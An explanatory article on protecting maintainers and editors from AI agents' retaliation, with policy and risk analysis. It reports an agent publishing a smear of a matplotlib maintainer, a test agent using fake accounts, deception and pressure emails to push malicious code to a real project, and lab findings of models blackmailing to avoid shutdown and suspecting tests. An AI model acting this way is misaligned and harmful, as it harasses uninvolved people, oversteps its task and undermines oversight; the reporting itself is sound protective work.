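# Anonymous, collective and rotating review as protection against retaliation by AI agents

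## How AI agents retaliate against the people who turn them down

Anonymous, collective and rotating review are ways of deciding what gets into a shared body of work without tying each refusal to one identifiable person. Such practices are old: scientific journals keep referees' names from authors, and many kinds of committees announce a decision without saying who voted for it. These practices gained a new use in 2026 because some submissions now come from AI agents. An AI agent is a program built on a language model that takes actions online, such as submitting code or publishing posts, with little or no human approval of each step. Its operator is the person or company that sets it up and runs it. Software projects, journals, encyclopedias and forums have gatekeepers, such as maintainers, editors and moderators, who decide whether to accept a submission. Some gatekeepers now turn agents'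 work away, and a few agents have retaliated. Retaliation here means any action meant to harm or pressure a gatekeeper because of a decision, such as a hostile post, a formal complaint or a threat.

### The matplotlib case

The case that made the problem widely known began in February 2026 at matplotlib, a free library for drawing charts in the Python programming language. People download it about 130 million times a month. Outsiders propose changes to its code by opening pull requests, and volunteers called maintainers either accept ("merge") or refuse ("close") them. Scott Shambaugh, an engineer and one of the maintainers, first described what followed in his post *An AI Agent Published a Hit Piece on Me* (2026).

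On 10 February an AI agent called MJ Rathbun, using the account crabby-rathbun, opened a pull request in matplotlib's code repository on GitHub. The change replaced a routine for joining arrays of numbers with a faster equivalent. The agent wrote on its blog, in *First Open Source Contribution* (Rathbun, 2026), that it first swapped all 52 uses of the slow routine across 20 files, and the project's automated tests failed almost at once. It then cut the change back to nine replacements in four files, which passed. In the pull request's description, which survives in Longterm Wiki's *PR #31132*, the agent claimed a speed-up of 24% or 36%, depending on the arrays.

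Both figures came from the issue that the pull request addressed (an issue is an entry in a project's public list of problems and tasks). Shambaugh had written the issue and run the benchmarks himself. In a follow-up post subtitled *More Things Have Happened*, he explained that this had taken him longer than making the change would have. He wanted to leave an easy, useful first task for a newcomer to programming, and the issue was labeled "Good first issue".

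Shambaugh closed the pull request on 11 February, according to *Regulating the Machine Contributor* (Manita and Amari, 2026), which compares how six open-source organisations treat AI contributions. He commented that the contributor's own website described it as an OpenClaw agent, and that "this issue is intended for human contributors". OpenClaw is free software that lets people give a language model a personality and leave it to act online from their own computers. Matplotlib already required every contribution to have a human behind it who understood the change, so Shambaugh considered the closure routine.

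The agent then searched Shambaugh's contribution history and the web for personal information about him. It published a post of about 1,100 words titled "Gatekeeping in Open Source: The Scott Shambaugh Story". The first half, which Longterm Wiki's *Gatekeeping in Open Source* preserves, quotes his closing comment and lists seven of his own merged changes, all meant to make matplotlib faster. The agent alleged hypocrisy because the project had merged his 25% speed-up but closed the agent's 36% one. It also claimed that Shambaugh felt threatened by a machine that could do his work and was protecting "his little fiefdom". Shambaugh says that the post also presented invented details as fact. The agent linked to the post under the closed pull request and commented, "Judge the code, not the coder. Your prejudice is hurting matplotlib", which Willison (2026) quotes in a note on *An AI Agent Published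 a Hit Piece on Me*.

The agent's second post, *Two Hours of War* (Rathbun, 2026), put the time from submission to public battle at two hours. Shambaugh later obtained a log of the account's GitHub activity and, in a third post, *Forensics and More Fallout*, placed the attack eight hours into an unbroken 59-hour stretch of work. The pull request fell within the same stretch, so the interval cannot have been longer than eight hours. The agent's post also listed lessons, among them "Research is weaponizable", and next steps. The agent planned to watch whether Shambaugh responded, consider appealing to the other maintainers, and document future incidents to support a case for the rights of AI contributors.

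The agent's apology, as given in Longterm Wiki's *Matplotlib Truce and Lessons Learned*, begins "I crossed a line in my response to a Matplotlib maintainer" and adds that the agent should have asked for clarification. But the attack post stayed online, and the agent kept sending code to other projects, as Shambaugh noted at the end of his first post, which the AI Incident Database (2026) reprints in full under Incident 1373. One of those projects was SymPy, a Python library for algebra, where contributors recognised the account within a day and warned the project's mailing list.

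Matplotlib's maintainers had discussed the speed-up further and decided that it was too fragile and too dependent on the machine to be worth having, so they would not have merged the code from anyone. The agent was right that Shambaugh had closed its request without a technical review, but wrong to claim that a good change had been rejected out of prejudice.

The operator came forward anonymously about six days after the attack, and Shambaugh published the explanation in a fourth post, *The Operator Came Forward*. The operator called the project a "social experiment" to see whether an agent could contribute to scientific software. The agent's job was to find bugs in science-related projects, fix them, open pull requests and blog about the work. It ran on an isolated virtual machine with its own accounts, and the operator switched it among models from several providers so that no single company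 could see everything it did. The operator supervised it with replies of five to ten words, such as "respond how you want". The operator denied ordering the attack or reading it beforehand, and claimed to have replied only "you should act more professional" when the agent reported the bad reception. The Decoder's *The operator behind the AI agent that defamed an open-source developer* quotes a conditional apology: "If this 'experiment' personally harmed you, I apologize." The operator never explained why the agent kept running for the six days after the attack.

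The operator also released the agent's "soul" document, OpenClaw's name for the file that sets an agent's personality. It was a page of plain English that called the agent a "scientific programming God" and told it to have strong opinions and not to "stand down". Its only stated rule was not to be an asshole or leak private information. Shambaugh was struck by how tame the document looked. He found no trace of jailbreaking, the contrived prompting people use to get a model past its safety training.

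### Who wrote the attack

Shambaugh assigns probabilities to three explanations, with 75% on the agent having researched, written and published the post without the operator's instruction, review or approval. One reason is that the activity log shows the account working at regular intervals day and night. Another is that the research and several posts of around 1,000 words appeared faster than a person could have produced them by hand. The agent already had a blog and the means to post to it. Its prose had the usual marks of machine writing, while the operator's had spelling mistakes and a different style of apostrophe, which suggests a person typing in a word processor. The agent apologised and attacked nobody else, which does not look like trolling, and the attack stayed up after the apology, as if nobody was monitoring the site.

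Within that 75%, he leaves open where the combative personality came from. The misspelled lines in the soul document look as though a human wrote them. But OpenClaw's standard version of the file includes text inviting the agent to rewrite it, and the operator could not say when "Don't stand down" was added.

Another 20% goes to the possibility that the operator ordered the post, or saw it coming and approved it. The evidence for this is mostly about the operator's credibility. The operator is anonymous and nobody can verify who they are. They waited six days, apologised half-heartedly and could have made up the soul document. They could also message the agent throughout the 59 hours, and might have wanted attention or just to make trouble. Profit is another possible motive, because somebody created a RATHBUN cryptocurrency an hour or two after the story took off, though Shambaugh suspects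 opportunists with no link to the agent.

The last 5% covers the possibility that a human was posing as an agent. Nothing like this attack had happened before, and an early study from Tsinghua University estimated that 54% of the activity on Moltbook, a social network meant for AI agents, came from people posing as bots.

The log is the firmest evidence behind these odds. It shows that software was running the account, but it doesn't rule out that someone typed an instruction during the attack. Shambaugh concedes in an interview with Weiss (2026), *The STEM Hero at the Front Lines of the AI Revolution*, that the attack took up one or two of the 59 hours and that someone could have been steering the agent for part of the time. Willison thought the post looked like something an OpenClaw agent might do on its own, but added that it is trivial to prompt an agent to do such things. The agent's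 blog also carried a copy of the soul document that matches the operator's except that the last several lines are missing. Shambaugh counts this match in favour of autonomy, but it should not count for much, because the operator could post to that blog too.

*Scheming in the wild* (2026), a collection of reported incidents of AI systems acting against their users' or other people's wishes, also cautiously favours a misaligned agent over a malicious prompt as the explanation. Better evidence is unlikely to turn up. Slashdot reported in *Hit Piece-Writing AI Deleted* that the operator had deleted the agent's virtual machine, and the operator says its contents cannot be recovered. So a 75% probability that no person was behind the attack seems reasonable.

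Shambaugh thinks it matters less than people suppose whether the operator ordered the smear. A gatekeeper has to plan for both possibilities. If the operator gave the order, anyone can now have a stranger researched and smeared at almost no cost. If not, a loosely supervised agent did it unprompted.

### What retaliation against a person needs

Under any of the three explanations, the attack used the same four things: a decision that an outsider could attribute to a specific person, a link from that person's account to their real identity, material about them, and a place to publish or complain. Matplotlib supplied the first two and most of the third.

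GitHub shows which account closed a pull request, and in this case it was Shambaugh's. He was applying a project rule, but the attack post described the closure as something that he personally had "decided". He was the visible decider, the person whose name outsiders see attached to a refusal, whoever made the decision. The agent blamed him alone, and its plans listed the other matplotlib maintainers as people it might appeal to, although the rule was as much theirs as his.

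The account was easy to link to a real person because it was named scottshambaugh. Many maintainers use their own names, which makes sense because a public record of contributions is a large part of what volunteers get in return. The operator was much harder to identify. Shambaugh told Weiss that it would take a subpoena to GitHub for an email address and then another to Google, which even then might not reveal a name.

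The agent found plenty of material about Shambaugh's work, including seven merged changes, each with a title and a date, which were enough for it to accuse him of hypocrisy. It found less about his private life than it might have, because he had already removed his details from data brokers, companies that collect and sell personal information, and had long been careful about what he posted under his real name. This kind of preparation is worth copying because it leaves an attacker fewer true secrets to use, but it does little to prevent false accusations, and the agent made up some details where it lacked facts.

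The agent published its attack on its own blog, which the operator had told it to keep so that they could follow its work without getting messages. Matplotlib's contributors saw the link in the comment thread under the closed pull request, and the post spread from there. Shambaugh estimated that about a quarter of the comments he saw across the internet took the agent's side, mostly in places where people had linked directly to its blog and readers had not seen his account or the full thread. The respected technology site Ars Technica then covered the story with quotations from Shambaugh that an AI tool had fabricated, adding a second set of machine-made falsehoods about him. It later withdrew the article and apologised.

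### What each protection takes away

A written policy states in advance which submissions a project will refuse, so the gatekeeper applies a rule rather than a personal preference. This weakens the claim that one person was responsible for the refusal. But the refusal still carries the gatekeeper's name, and the attacker still has material to use against that person and a place to publish it. Matplotlib had a policy and Shambaugh became a target anyway, although the agent did cite the policy in its apology.

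A committee or project issues a collective decision as a body, without saying who voted how. An outsider then can't attribute the decision to one person, provided that the refusal also comes from an account belonging to the body. If the members' names are public, an attacker willing to target any one of them can still use their identities and records. The most likely target is the chair, who leads the body and usually signs its decisions.

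Rotation passes review duty among several people, by schedule or by lot. Used alone, it removes none of the four things, because each refusal still carries the name of whoever was on duty that week. But it keeps any one person from building up a long history of refusals for an agent to search. Combined with anonymity, it also keeps outsiders from assuming that the usual reviewer made the decision.

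When the decider is anonymous, an outsider knows only that the refusal came from someone in the anonymity set, which is everyone who might have made the decision as far as the outsider can tell. An attacker who can't tell who made the decision has little use for anybody's identity or past, although a group of two hides very little.

A pseudonym is a lasting name that is not the person's legal name. The refusal is still linked to an account, whose earlier decisions can be used as material for an attack, but the account is no longer linked to the person's legal name and so to an employer or a home address. Wikipedia's volunteer editors, who have also blocked an AI agent, mostly work under pseudonyms. Anonymity and pseudonymity are both vulnerable to deanonymization, which means working out who is behind an anonymous text or a pseudonym. If that succeeds, the attacker again has both the person's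 identity and the material.

None of the protections on this list stops an agent from publishing elsewhere. A project can lock its own comment threads, but it can't control other people's websites.

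## How likely retaliation is and how much harm it does

All of these protections take time or reduce openness, so whoever runs a gate should first ask how likely an attack is, but no good count of attacks exists. In mid-November 2026 the researcher Matias (2026) asked on a social network whether anyone was collecting examples of AI agents used for harassment and intimidation. The post's only example was the attack on Shambaugh, which had happened nine months earlier. Known cases are therefore a minimum, and only two have detailed public accounts.

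### The documented cases

An AI agent's public attack on Shambaugh at matplotlib happened in ordinary use, but nobody can be sure that the agent acted unprompted. Shambaugh estimates a 75% chance that it did.

The other case began while the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that examines new AI models, was testing how well several of them could hack. According to AISI's *Incident Report* (2026), between 25 and 28 July an agent running on Anthropic's Mythos 5 model tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and pressed the project's maintainer to approve it.

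The agent had to retrieve a protected piece of data from a small practice network, but a mistake in the instructions ruled out the intended route (Constantin, 2026, *Claude Mythos 5 made fake accounts to push malware on real developers*). The agent noticed that a machine in the network contacted GitHub, guessed which project it downloaded software from, and targeted that project, whose developers had nothing to do with the test.

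The agent researched the maintainers and disguised its malicious pull request as an ordinary bug fix. iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test* reports that the agent then created a second account, which posed as an independent reviewer and vouched for the code, and emailed the developers to press for approval. When another GitHub user flagged the code as malicious, the agent denied it, swapped in a new malicious version and claimed to have fixed an accidental mistake. Constantin also quotes it telling a maintainer, "I don't think your warning is fair". It considered returning under a new identity. The maintainer refused the code.

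The evidence that nobody ordered the deception is much better here than in Shambaugh's case, because AISI had the agent's full transcripts. The testers set the goal and never told the agent to deceive anyone. But they had given it open internet access and switched off the filters that normally block hacking, so the case is a poor guide to ordinary use. The faulty instructions only partly explain the behaviour, because it also occurred in some runs where the agent had what it needed to solve the task properly. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports unsanctioned actions that affected real people or organisations in nine of 43 Mythos 5 runs. AISI found one more such run among the 79 with other models, and saw no clear sign of similar behaviour outside testing.

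Much of this pressure was meant to obtain approval rather than punish a refusal. It still belongs in the inventory because the agent kept it up after people challenged its code, and a refused agent could use the same methods. The inventory also includes the dispute between Wikipedia's editors and the agent they blocked. It leaves out even serious incidents if they involved no gatekeeper. For example, Axios' *Safety testers find more examples of OpenAI, Anthropic models hacking during testing* (2026) describes OpenAI models breaking into a real website because it shared its name with a fictional company in their test, but nobody had turned the models down.

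### Which forms have happened and which people fear

The matplotlib case involved a public attack. The July case involved private contact with the target, by email and through a file-transfer service, and fake supporters in the review thread. Fake supporters can distort group decisions, because a project that counts approvals from outsiders may count one agent several times.

Private pressure probably goes unreported more often than public attacks. AISI found the July messages only because its security monitoring flagged traffic through Tor, a network that hides where a connection comes from, and staff then read the transcripts. In ordinary use, only the sender and the recipient know about a threatening email unless the recipient publishes it.

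Complaints through official channels got no further than a plan at matplotlib, where the agent listed an appeal to the other maintainers among its possible next steps. Neither of the two detailed cases includes a letter to an employer or a legal threat. Shambaugh fears that the accusations against him could reach an employer indirectly, if a personnel department asks a chatbot to review his job application and the chatbot finds the attack post and repeats them. He also fears blackmail by agents that piece together someone's secrets from reused usernames and open social media accounts, or invent an affair. These are only fears so far, but an agent that can email a developer can already email the developer's employer or threaten to sue.

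### What laboratory tests found

Evidence that models will pressure a particular person goes back to June 2025, when Anthropic reported experiments on models facing shutdown. Shambaugh recounts that the models tried to prevent it by threatening to expose extramarital affairs, by leaking confidential information and by taking lethal actions. Anthropic called the scenarios contrived and extremely unlikely, and the stakes were much higher than when a pull request is closed.

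The most relevant tests of 2026 models followed from the July case. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) first replayed the incident in a simulation. In long tasks, software periodically summarises a model's work so far, and the model continues from the summary. The researchers took the summary from just before Mythos 5 submitted its malicious code and added up to 16 pieces of evidence that the maintainer was a real person with no part in the test. Mythos 5 continued the attack in every run, even with all 16, although when asked directly it usually answered that the attack would harm a real person. When the researchers then added a section headed "DO NOT ATTACK", it still attacked in 3 of 25 runs.

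In most of its answers, the model's reasons for treating the maintainer as simulated included a file of instructions for an AI coding assistant in the project's repository, or a profile that mentioned AI tools. It often cited an invitation to contribute as well. Many real maintainers have all three, which should worry anyone who runs a small project.

The second experiment tested eight models in 100 simulated hacking challenges and recorded how far each went in attacking outsiders such as open-source maintainers. Mythos 5 tried to deliver malicious code in 60% of runs and GPT-6 Astra, from OpenAI, in 32%. Opus 4.8 did so in 8% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 7%. The other four did so in at most 1% of runs, and two of them never did.

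These percentages don't measure how often models pressured people, because a model could deliver the code without trying to influence a human reviewer. Järviniemi and colleagues report that rate separately for Opus 4.8, which created a fake identity in 27% of runs and tried to influence a reviewer in 6%. Both rates might have been higher in longer tests, since most of its runs hit a length limit.

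Anthropic's models released after Mythos 5 did much better, but they also suspected far more often that they were being tested on whether they behave as their developers intend, so the researchers couldn't tell whether the models had improved or had only recognised the test. GPT-6 Astra stated in 89% of its runs that the results it was getting were fabricated, so it might act differently on the real internet.

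When Mythos 5 held back, its stated reason was usually a practical obstacle, such as failing to get an email account or pass GitHub's sign-up check. Newer models' stated reason was more often that an attack would be harmful or outside their task. So for some models, ordinary barriers prevent some of the attacks that good behaviour should prevent.

All of these scenarios started from failed attempts at a hacking challenge, with the models' usual filters off. They show that several current models can deceive or pressure a stranger who is blocking their goal, and that some do so readily. Gatekeepers need to know how often an agent attacks somebody for refusing an honest contribution, which these scenarios don't measure.

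### How serious the threat is

Sceptics can point out that there are few cases and that a human may have been behind the best-known one. In February, 404 Media's *Ars Technica Pulls Article With AI Fabricated Quotes About AI Generated Article* said there was no way to know whether the matplotlib agent was acting on its own or was an agent at all, and called AI agents overhyped. The activity log that Shambaugh later obtained is good evidence of an agent at work, but it doesn't rule out a human posing as one, and nobody has settled whether the operator wanted the attack.

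Maintainers did not change their decision in either detailed case. Matplotlib did not merge the code, and the maintainer in the July case refused the malicious change. AISI was less reassured by its own case, because in several instances only an alert person, and no technical barrier, kept the agent from succeeding.

Shambaugh argues that attacks like the one on him are now easy to produce, hard to trace and effective, whoever directs them. In his second post, he argues that a malicious person could once ruin a few lives at a time, but one person with a hundred agents could reach thousands. Abuse on this scale used to fall mainly on public figures.

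In his third post, Shambaugh contrasts the agent's accountability with that of the journalist responsible for the false quotations in Ars Technica. The journalist apologised, and more than 1,300 commenters knew whom to blame. He had no such recourse against the agent, since it had no reputation to lose and its operator was unknown.

The argument that agents can retaliate easily is convincing, but ease alone doesn't lead to attacks. Agents sent projects so much work in 2026 that if even one refusal in a hundred had led to a public attack, Matias would hardly have needed to ask for examples in November.

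The evidence that the attack was effective is weaker. It rests on Shambaugh's informal estimate that a quarter of the comments he saw sided with the agent, which doesn't show what employers or colleagues thought. He called the attack "ineffectual" but argued that it would work today against the right person. He also tested how chatbots would interpret the story, but the results were inconclusive because many of them ended the conversation early. Two readers of his blog suspected that people had planted text on the agent's pages that makes Anthropic's models refuse to continue.

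His own experience probably understates the harm to a typical target. He recognised at once that the writer was a machine, so he didn't have to wonder whether an obsessive stranger might physically harm him. He had already frozen his credit reports, and he had the time and skill to spend hours that day writing a reply that became better known than the attack. If a maintainer without those advantages had been the target, the agent's version might have been the only one online.

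Retaliation is therefore probably rare, as the sceptics argue, but one attack can do serious harm, as Shambaugh argues. Someone setting up a gate mainly needs to know how many opportunities there will be for an attack.

### Estimating the risk at one gate

Let *n* be the number of agent submissions that a gate refuses in a year, and *p* the chance that any one refusal leads to retaliation. The expected number of attacks per year is *n* × *p*. If refusals are independent, the chance of at least one attack in a year is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*n*.

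A project can count *n* from its own records. Axios' *AI agents spam the volunteers securing open-source software* gives a rough idea of scale, using an estimate by Christopher Robinson of the Open Source Security Foundation. Before the surge in AI-written reports, a less popular project received about one bug report a month and a popular one two or three a week. Now some receive hundreds at one time. Most of these reports may be refused, since Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the widely used program curl, estimated that fewer than 5% of the reports it received in 2025 were legitimate.

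Nobody has measured *p*, so any value is an assumption. If gatekeepers refused 100,000 agent submissions in 2026 and only one attack in ten became public, one publicly known attack would imply ten real ones, and *p* would be 1 in 10,000. Both inputs are guesses, and if each is wrong by a factor of ten in the same direction, the result is wrong by a factor of a hundred. The table therefore gives the yearly chance of at least one attack for a range of values of *p*.

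| Refusals per year | *p* = 1 in 100,000 | *p* = 1 in 10,000 | *p* = 1 in 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 (one a month) | 0.01% | 0.1% | 1.2% |
| 130 (two or three a week) | 0.1% | 1.3% | 12% |
| 2,000 (a flooded project) | 2% | 18% | 86% |

A year without retaliation at one project does little to narrow the range for *p*. If a project has made *N* refusals without retaliation, it can rule out, with 95% confidence, only values of *p* above roughly 3/*N*. After 300 such refusals, the true rate could still be as high as 1 in 100, which is higher than any rate in the table.

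One operator can run many agents and one agent can submit many times, so refusals are not fully independent. In AISI's tests, an agent left accounts and instructions on GitHub that later agents found and used. Attacks are therefore likely to cluster, which makes a year with no attacks more likely than the table shows, and a bad year worse. The value of *p* will change as new models come out, so a project should redo the estimate at least once a year. The result applies to the gate as a whole, and a rota would divide it among the reviewers.

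The last step is to compare the expected harm with the time that protection takes. Suppose an attack would take up 100 hours of its target's time. At 130 refusals a year and a *p* of 1 in 10,000, the expected loss is 1.3 hours a year. That would justify spending an hour to set up a shared account for refusals, but not adding ten minutes to every refusal, which would take about 22 hours a year. Even at 1 in 1,000, the expected loss is 13 hours a year, so the slower procedure would still take more time than it saves.

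Hours are a poor measure of harm when an attack could make a volunteer quit, or expose something that would put them in danger or make them lose their job. A project should ask its gatekeepers privately whether any of them faces these risks. If someone does, the project should keep that person's name off refusals, even if the average risk is low.

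## Writing a policy that makes the refusal a matter of rule

A written policy takes a few hours to draft and adds almost no time to each refusal, so it is practical even for a low-risk project. The policy settles in advance what the project accepts, so the reviewer only has to decide whether a submission qualifies. Without a policy, the reviewer has to decide both on the spot, and a refused contributor can call both decisions personal.

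The main code repository of the Rust programming language long had no public rules on AI. Nelson (2026) recounts in *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* that reviewers enforced their unpublished rules inconsistently and that newcomers did not know what the rules were. Five Rust teams have since adopted a policy that Nelson drafted, partly so that reviewers can point to it when they close a pull request. Consistent enforcement also helps protect reviewers from retaliation. The agent at matplotlib searched its target's record for signs of hypocrisy, and another agent doing the same could present every earlier exception as proof of bias.

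### What current policies require

Most projects that have a policy accept AI-assisted work. Hora, Robbes and Zacchiroli (2026), in *We Permit the Use of AI, but [...]*, collected 281 policies, mainly from the 2,000 most popular repositories on GitHub. They found that 83.3% permit or encourage AI in code and 14.9% forbid it. Permission usually has conditions. Of the policies, 67.3% require a person to understand, review or test the work, 48.8% require contributors to disclose AI use, and 43.4% hold the contributor responsible for the result. The group's earlier study of 118 policies, *AI Policy, Disclosure, and Human in the Loop* (2026), found that 78% allowed AI, but the samples differ, so the higher figure in the later study doesn't prove that projects have become more permissive. Projects are less accepting of agents that work alone. Hora and colleagues counted 26 bans on them, some in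 projects that otherwise allow AI tools.

The strictest policies are bans. *Project:Council/AI policy* (2024), from the Linux distribution Gentoo, forbids any content created with the help of language-processing AI, for reasons of copyright, quality and ethics. The *Code of Conduct* of the programming language Zig also rules out using a language model to translate a comment, find a bug or brainstorm. Bans can keep good work out of a project. Willison (2026) reported in April that the developers of Bun, a large program written in Zig, had modified their own copy of Zig so that Bun compiled four times faster. Because of the ban, they did not offer the change to the Zig project.

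Under English Wikipedia's rule of 20 March 2026, "the use of LLMs to generate or rewrite article content is prohibited", as quoted in Gizmodo's *AI Agent Runs the ‘I’m Being Censored’ Playbook* (2026). Editors may still use a language model to copyedit their own writing and to help with translation. *Wikipedia editors adopt stronger rules against AI-generated content* (Adair, 2026) explains that the previous guideline barred only new articles generated from scratch. Wikipedia's editors adopt guidelines by consensus, and those who joined the discussion overwhelmingly supported the change, by 40 to 2 according to Quartz and 44 to 2 according to other reports.

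Other policies allow AI but require a human who understands the work and takes responsibility for it. LLVM, a collection of tools for building compilers, lets contributors use any tool if they review all generated text and code before asking anyone else to. They must also be able to answer questions about it and label substantial AI-generated content. Agents may not act in the project's spaces without human approval. Matplotlib's *Contributing guide* is stricter. Contributors may use AI to understand existing code or get ideas, but not to solve problems they couldn't solve without it. Bots and agents may not open issues or pull requests, or post comments.

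QEMU, a program that imitates one kind of computer on another, recently replaced its ban on AI-generated contributions with a rule of this kind. Its *Code provenance*, as it stood in August 2026, told maintainers to decline a contribution "if use of AI is either known or suspected", mainly because the copyright status of AI output was unclear. OpenNET's *Проект QEMU разрешил приём изменений, созданных при помощи AI* (2026) reports that since December the project has accepted AI-generated code if the contributor takes responsibility for it and marks it with an "AI-used-for" label. Large AI-generated changes are not yet allowed, and only humans may write to the maintainers.

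Disclosure rules are the least demanding policies. The developers of curl, a program for transferring data, introduced a disclosure rule for security reports in 2025 after receiving a run of worthless AI-written reports. Reporters must disclose AI use at the outset and make sure that the report is accurate (Open Source Security, 2025). The project judges pull requests by the quality of the code. In its *Vulnerability Disclosure Policy*, curl now also asks people to explain problems "in your own human voice". Linux, by contrast, has stopped requiring contributors to declare AI use, according to Slashdot's *Linux Maintainers Can Now Submit AI-Generated Code Without Declaring It* (2026).

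These rules change quickly. Hora and colleagues tracked 92 stand-alone policy files, of which 84 dated from 2026, and maintainers had already revised about half. Linuxiac's *Libreboot Reverses AI Code Ban, Adopts Reduction Policy* (2026) reports that Libreboot, a project that makes free start-up software for computers, replaced its total ban in November with a policy of reducing AI-generated code. The search engine Meilisearch seems to have become stricter. Hora and colleagues quote a rule requiring its contributors to disclose AI use, but by November the catalogue Open Source Says No listed it as refusing all AI-generated content from outsiders. A refusal should therefore link to the dated version of the rule in force when it was issued. Otherwise a refused contributor can point to a later, softer version and claim that the reviewer made the rule up.

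### What the policy needs to contain

The policy needs a criterion that two reviewers would apply in the same way. LLVM's central test is whether a contribution is worth more to the project than the time it takes to review. LLVM acknowledges that the factors involved are "impossible to weigh objectively" and leaves the decision to the maintainers, which makes the refusal a personal judgement again. Matplotlib's maintainers reserve the right to reject "low-value contributions that we believe are AI generated", which requires them to judge both value and origin.

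The policy should also say what evidence is enough for reviewers to apply the criterion and who may grant an exception. QEMU's developers argued about exceptions in May, when Bonzini (2026) proposed in *docs/devel* to relax the ban. Under this draft, contributors could use AI to help with tests, documentation, mechanical changes and bug fixes of up to 20 lines. For anything else, they would ask the relevant maintainer first.

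Peter Maydell, another QEMU developer, objected to leaving this to individual maintainers. He argued that if the purpose was to limit the damage from code that might infringe copyright, the whole project should enforce the restriction. Michael Tsirkin replied that a maintainer could recognise code so specific to QEMU that accidental copying was very unlikely. Bonzini gave examples of useful work that a fixed list would exclude. Both sides have a point about the code, but Maydell's approach protects reviewers better, because when one maintainer can grant an exception, a refused contributor can blame that maintainer for withholding it.

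Standard closing text saves reviewers from improvising. LLVM supplies a paragraph for maintainers to paste, which begins "This PR doesn't appear to comply with our policy on tool-generated content". It asks the contributor to explain why the change is worth reviewing and links to the policy. The wording works well because it is about the pull request and allows that the maintainer may be mistaken. If the contributor doesn't improve the change, the maintainer passes the case to a moderation team, which can lock the conversation, so the maintainer doesn't have to continue the argument alone.

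The policy should also record who adopted it, and preferably a group should adopt it. Gentoo's council approved its ban unanimously (Górny 2024, *AI policy approved*). Stenberg asked curl's mailing list for comments on a draft (Stenberg 2025, *AI guidelines*). Group approval or public consultation makes it harder to present the rule as one reviewer's prejudice. A small project without a council can copy one of the four established texts in ai-policy.dev's *AI Contribution Policies*, which range from accepting agents' submissions to forbidding any AI assistance.

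Finally, the refused contributor needs somewhere to appeal other than the reviewer's inbox. Zig's code of conduct shows what to avoid. It names two paid staff members as contacts for enforcement, bars discussion of the code of conduct in the project's spaces, and directs objections to one of them personally. Paid staff may accept that exposure as part of their job, but volunteers shouldn't have to. A shared address, answered by someone who did not make the decision, gives contributors a place to appeal without exposing a named person.

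It is unknown how common these last three parts are. Hora and colleagues classified the policies by what they require of contributors, so their figures don't show how many policies include closing text, an adopting body or a route of appeal.

### Why matplotlib's policy did not protect Shambaugh

The agent blamed Shambaugh alone, although he was applying a policy that other developers thought well of. Twelve days after the closure, a developer of NuttX, an operating system for small devices, started a vote on adopting the policy verbatim (NuttX, 2026).

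One reason is that GitHub displayed Shambaugh's account next to the closure, which no policy wording can change. His comment also cited the discussion under an issue he had opened himself and did not mention the contributing guide, so the agent could read the refusal as Shambaugh enforcing his own wish. He referred the agent to the project's policy and guide in a later reply, after the attack.

Linking to the guide might not have stopped the agent, because it objected to the rule itself. But doing so would have let anyone who followed the agent's link to the pull request see at once that the rule was the project's.

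The policy also failed earlier, because it did not stop the agent from submitting the code. Mossdorf's *WTF* quotes the agent's apology, in which it promised to read project guidelines more carefully before contributing. Some projects now address agents directly in the files that coding agents usually read. Hora and colleagues quote the instructions for llama.cpp, a program for running language models, which tell fully autonomous agents to stop and to remove the project from their list of targets. Such instructions give fair notice even to agents that ignore them, and when an agent obeys, no reviewer has to refuse its code and risk retaliation.

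Public shaming probably works against this aim. The maintainers of Ghostty, a terminal program, put people who submit bad AI-generated work on a public list that other projects can use. The list may deter careless contributors, but it also gives an angry operator a public grievance.

### The charge of discrimination

The matplotlib agent's main complaint was that the project had judged what it was instead of its code. A rule about who may contribute can draw the same complaint, however politely the reviewer applies it, because the project would treat identical changes differently depending on who sent them.

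The best reason to refuse even a perfect fix from an agent is that a project wants more from a contribution than code. Shambaugh had reserved the issue for a newcomer, and an agent's fix would have taken away that chance to learn. LLVM forbids AI fixes for such issues for the same reason. Nelson argues more broadly that a polished pull request used to show that its author had put in effort, understood the change and might stay to help, so reviewers were willing to spend time on that person. With an autonomous agent, there may be nobody to teach. Somebody must also answer for the change later, and Shambaugh told the agent that this responsibility lay with whoever had deployed it.

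These reasons apply even to agents that write good code, as many now do. A policy should state such reasons next to the rule and describe what a contributor has to do, for example "a person must submit each change and be able to explain it". This still keeps out an agent acting alone, but it lets the operator contribute. The policy of DSPy, a library for building software on language models, does this by telling agents to have their users submit the work themselves.

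A dispute on Wikipedia suggests that agents may find rules about conduct easier to accept than measures improvised by individual editors. In early March 2026, before the new ban, editors blocked an agent called TomWikiAssist for running an unapproved bot. Gizmodo reports that the agent acknowledged on its blog that it had edited at scale without approval, and called the block "Fair". It complained instead about what individual editors had improvised, namely their questions about who controlled it and one editor's attempt to disable it with text meant to stop Anthropic's models. This is weak evidence, since the agent's operator said he "might have suggested" that it write about the experience.

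### Rules about the submitter and rules about the work

A policy can hold every submission to the same standard instead of setting rules based on who or what made it. These two kinds of rule differ most when a reviewer can't tell whether AI was involved.

A reviewer can easily apply a ban on agents when an account's profile identifies it as one, as it did at matplotlib. Otherwise the reviewer has to rely on an admission or a guess. A rule against agents would not have exposed the disguised one in the July incident. Reviewers can also mistake a person for an agent. Tech Newsday's *Wikipedia bans AI-generated content in articles, allows limited editing use* notes that the encyclopedia's rule states that human writing can resemble AI output.

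Even a reviewer who guesses well will wrongly accuse many people if AI submissions are uncommon. Suppose a reviewer recognises 90% of AI-generated submissions and mistakes 5% of human ones for AI. If 300 of 1,000 submissions are AI-generated, the reviewer refuses 270 correctly and 35 wrongly, so about one refusal in nine is a mistake. If only 50 are AI-generated, the reviewer refuses 45 correctly and about 48 wrongly, so more than half of the refusals are mistakes. Someone wrongly accused of passing off a machine's work as their own has a grievance against the reviewer and, like an AI agent, can retaliate.

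Rules about the work avoid this problem if they apply to every contributor. Anyone can check whether a bug report includes steps that reproduce the bug, or whether a change passes the project's tests. The maintainers of Kilo Code, a coding tool, ask contributors to keep no more than three pull requests open at a time, which a reviewer can check by counting. QEMU's proposed 20-line limit is less useful here because it applied only to AI-assisted fixes, and a reviewer would still have needed to know whether AI was involved.

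| Rule | How a reviewer checks it | What happens if the reviewer misjudges AI use |
|---|---|---|
| No AI assistance (Gentoo, Zig) | By an admission or a guess | An honest person faces an accusation, or hidden AI use gets through |
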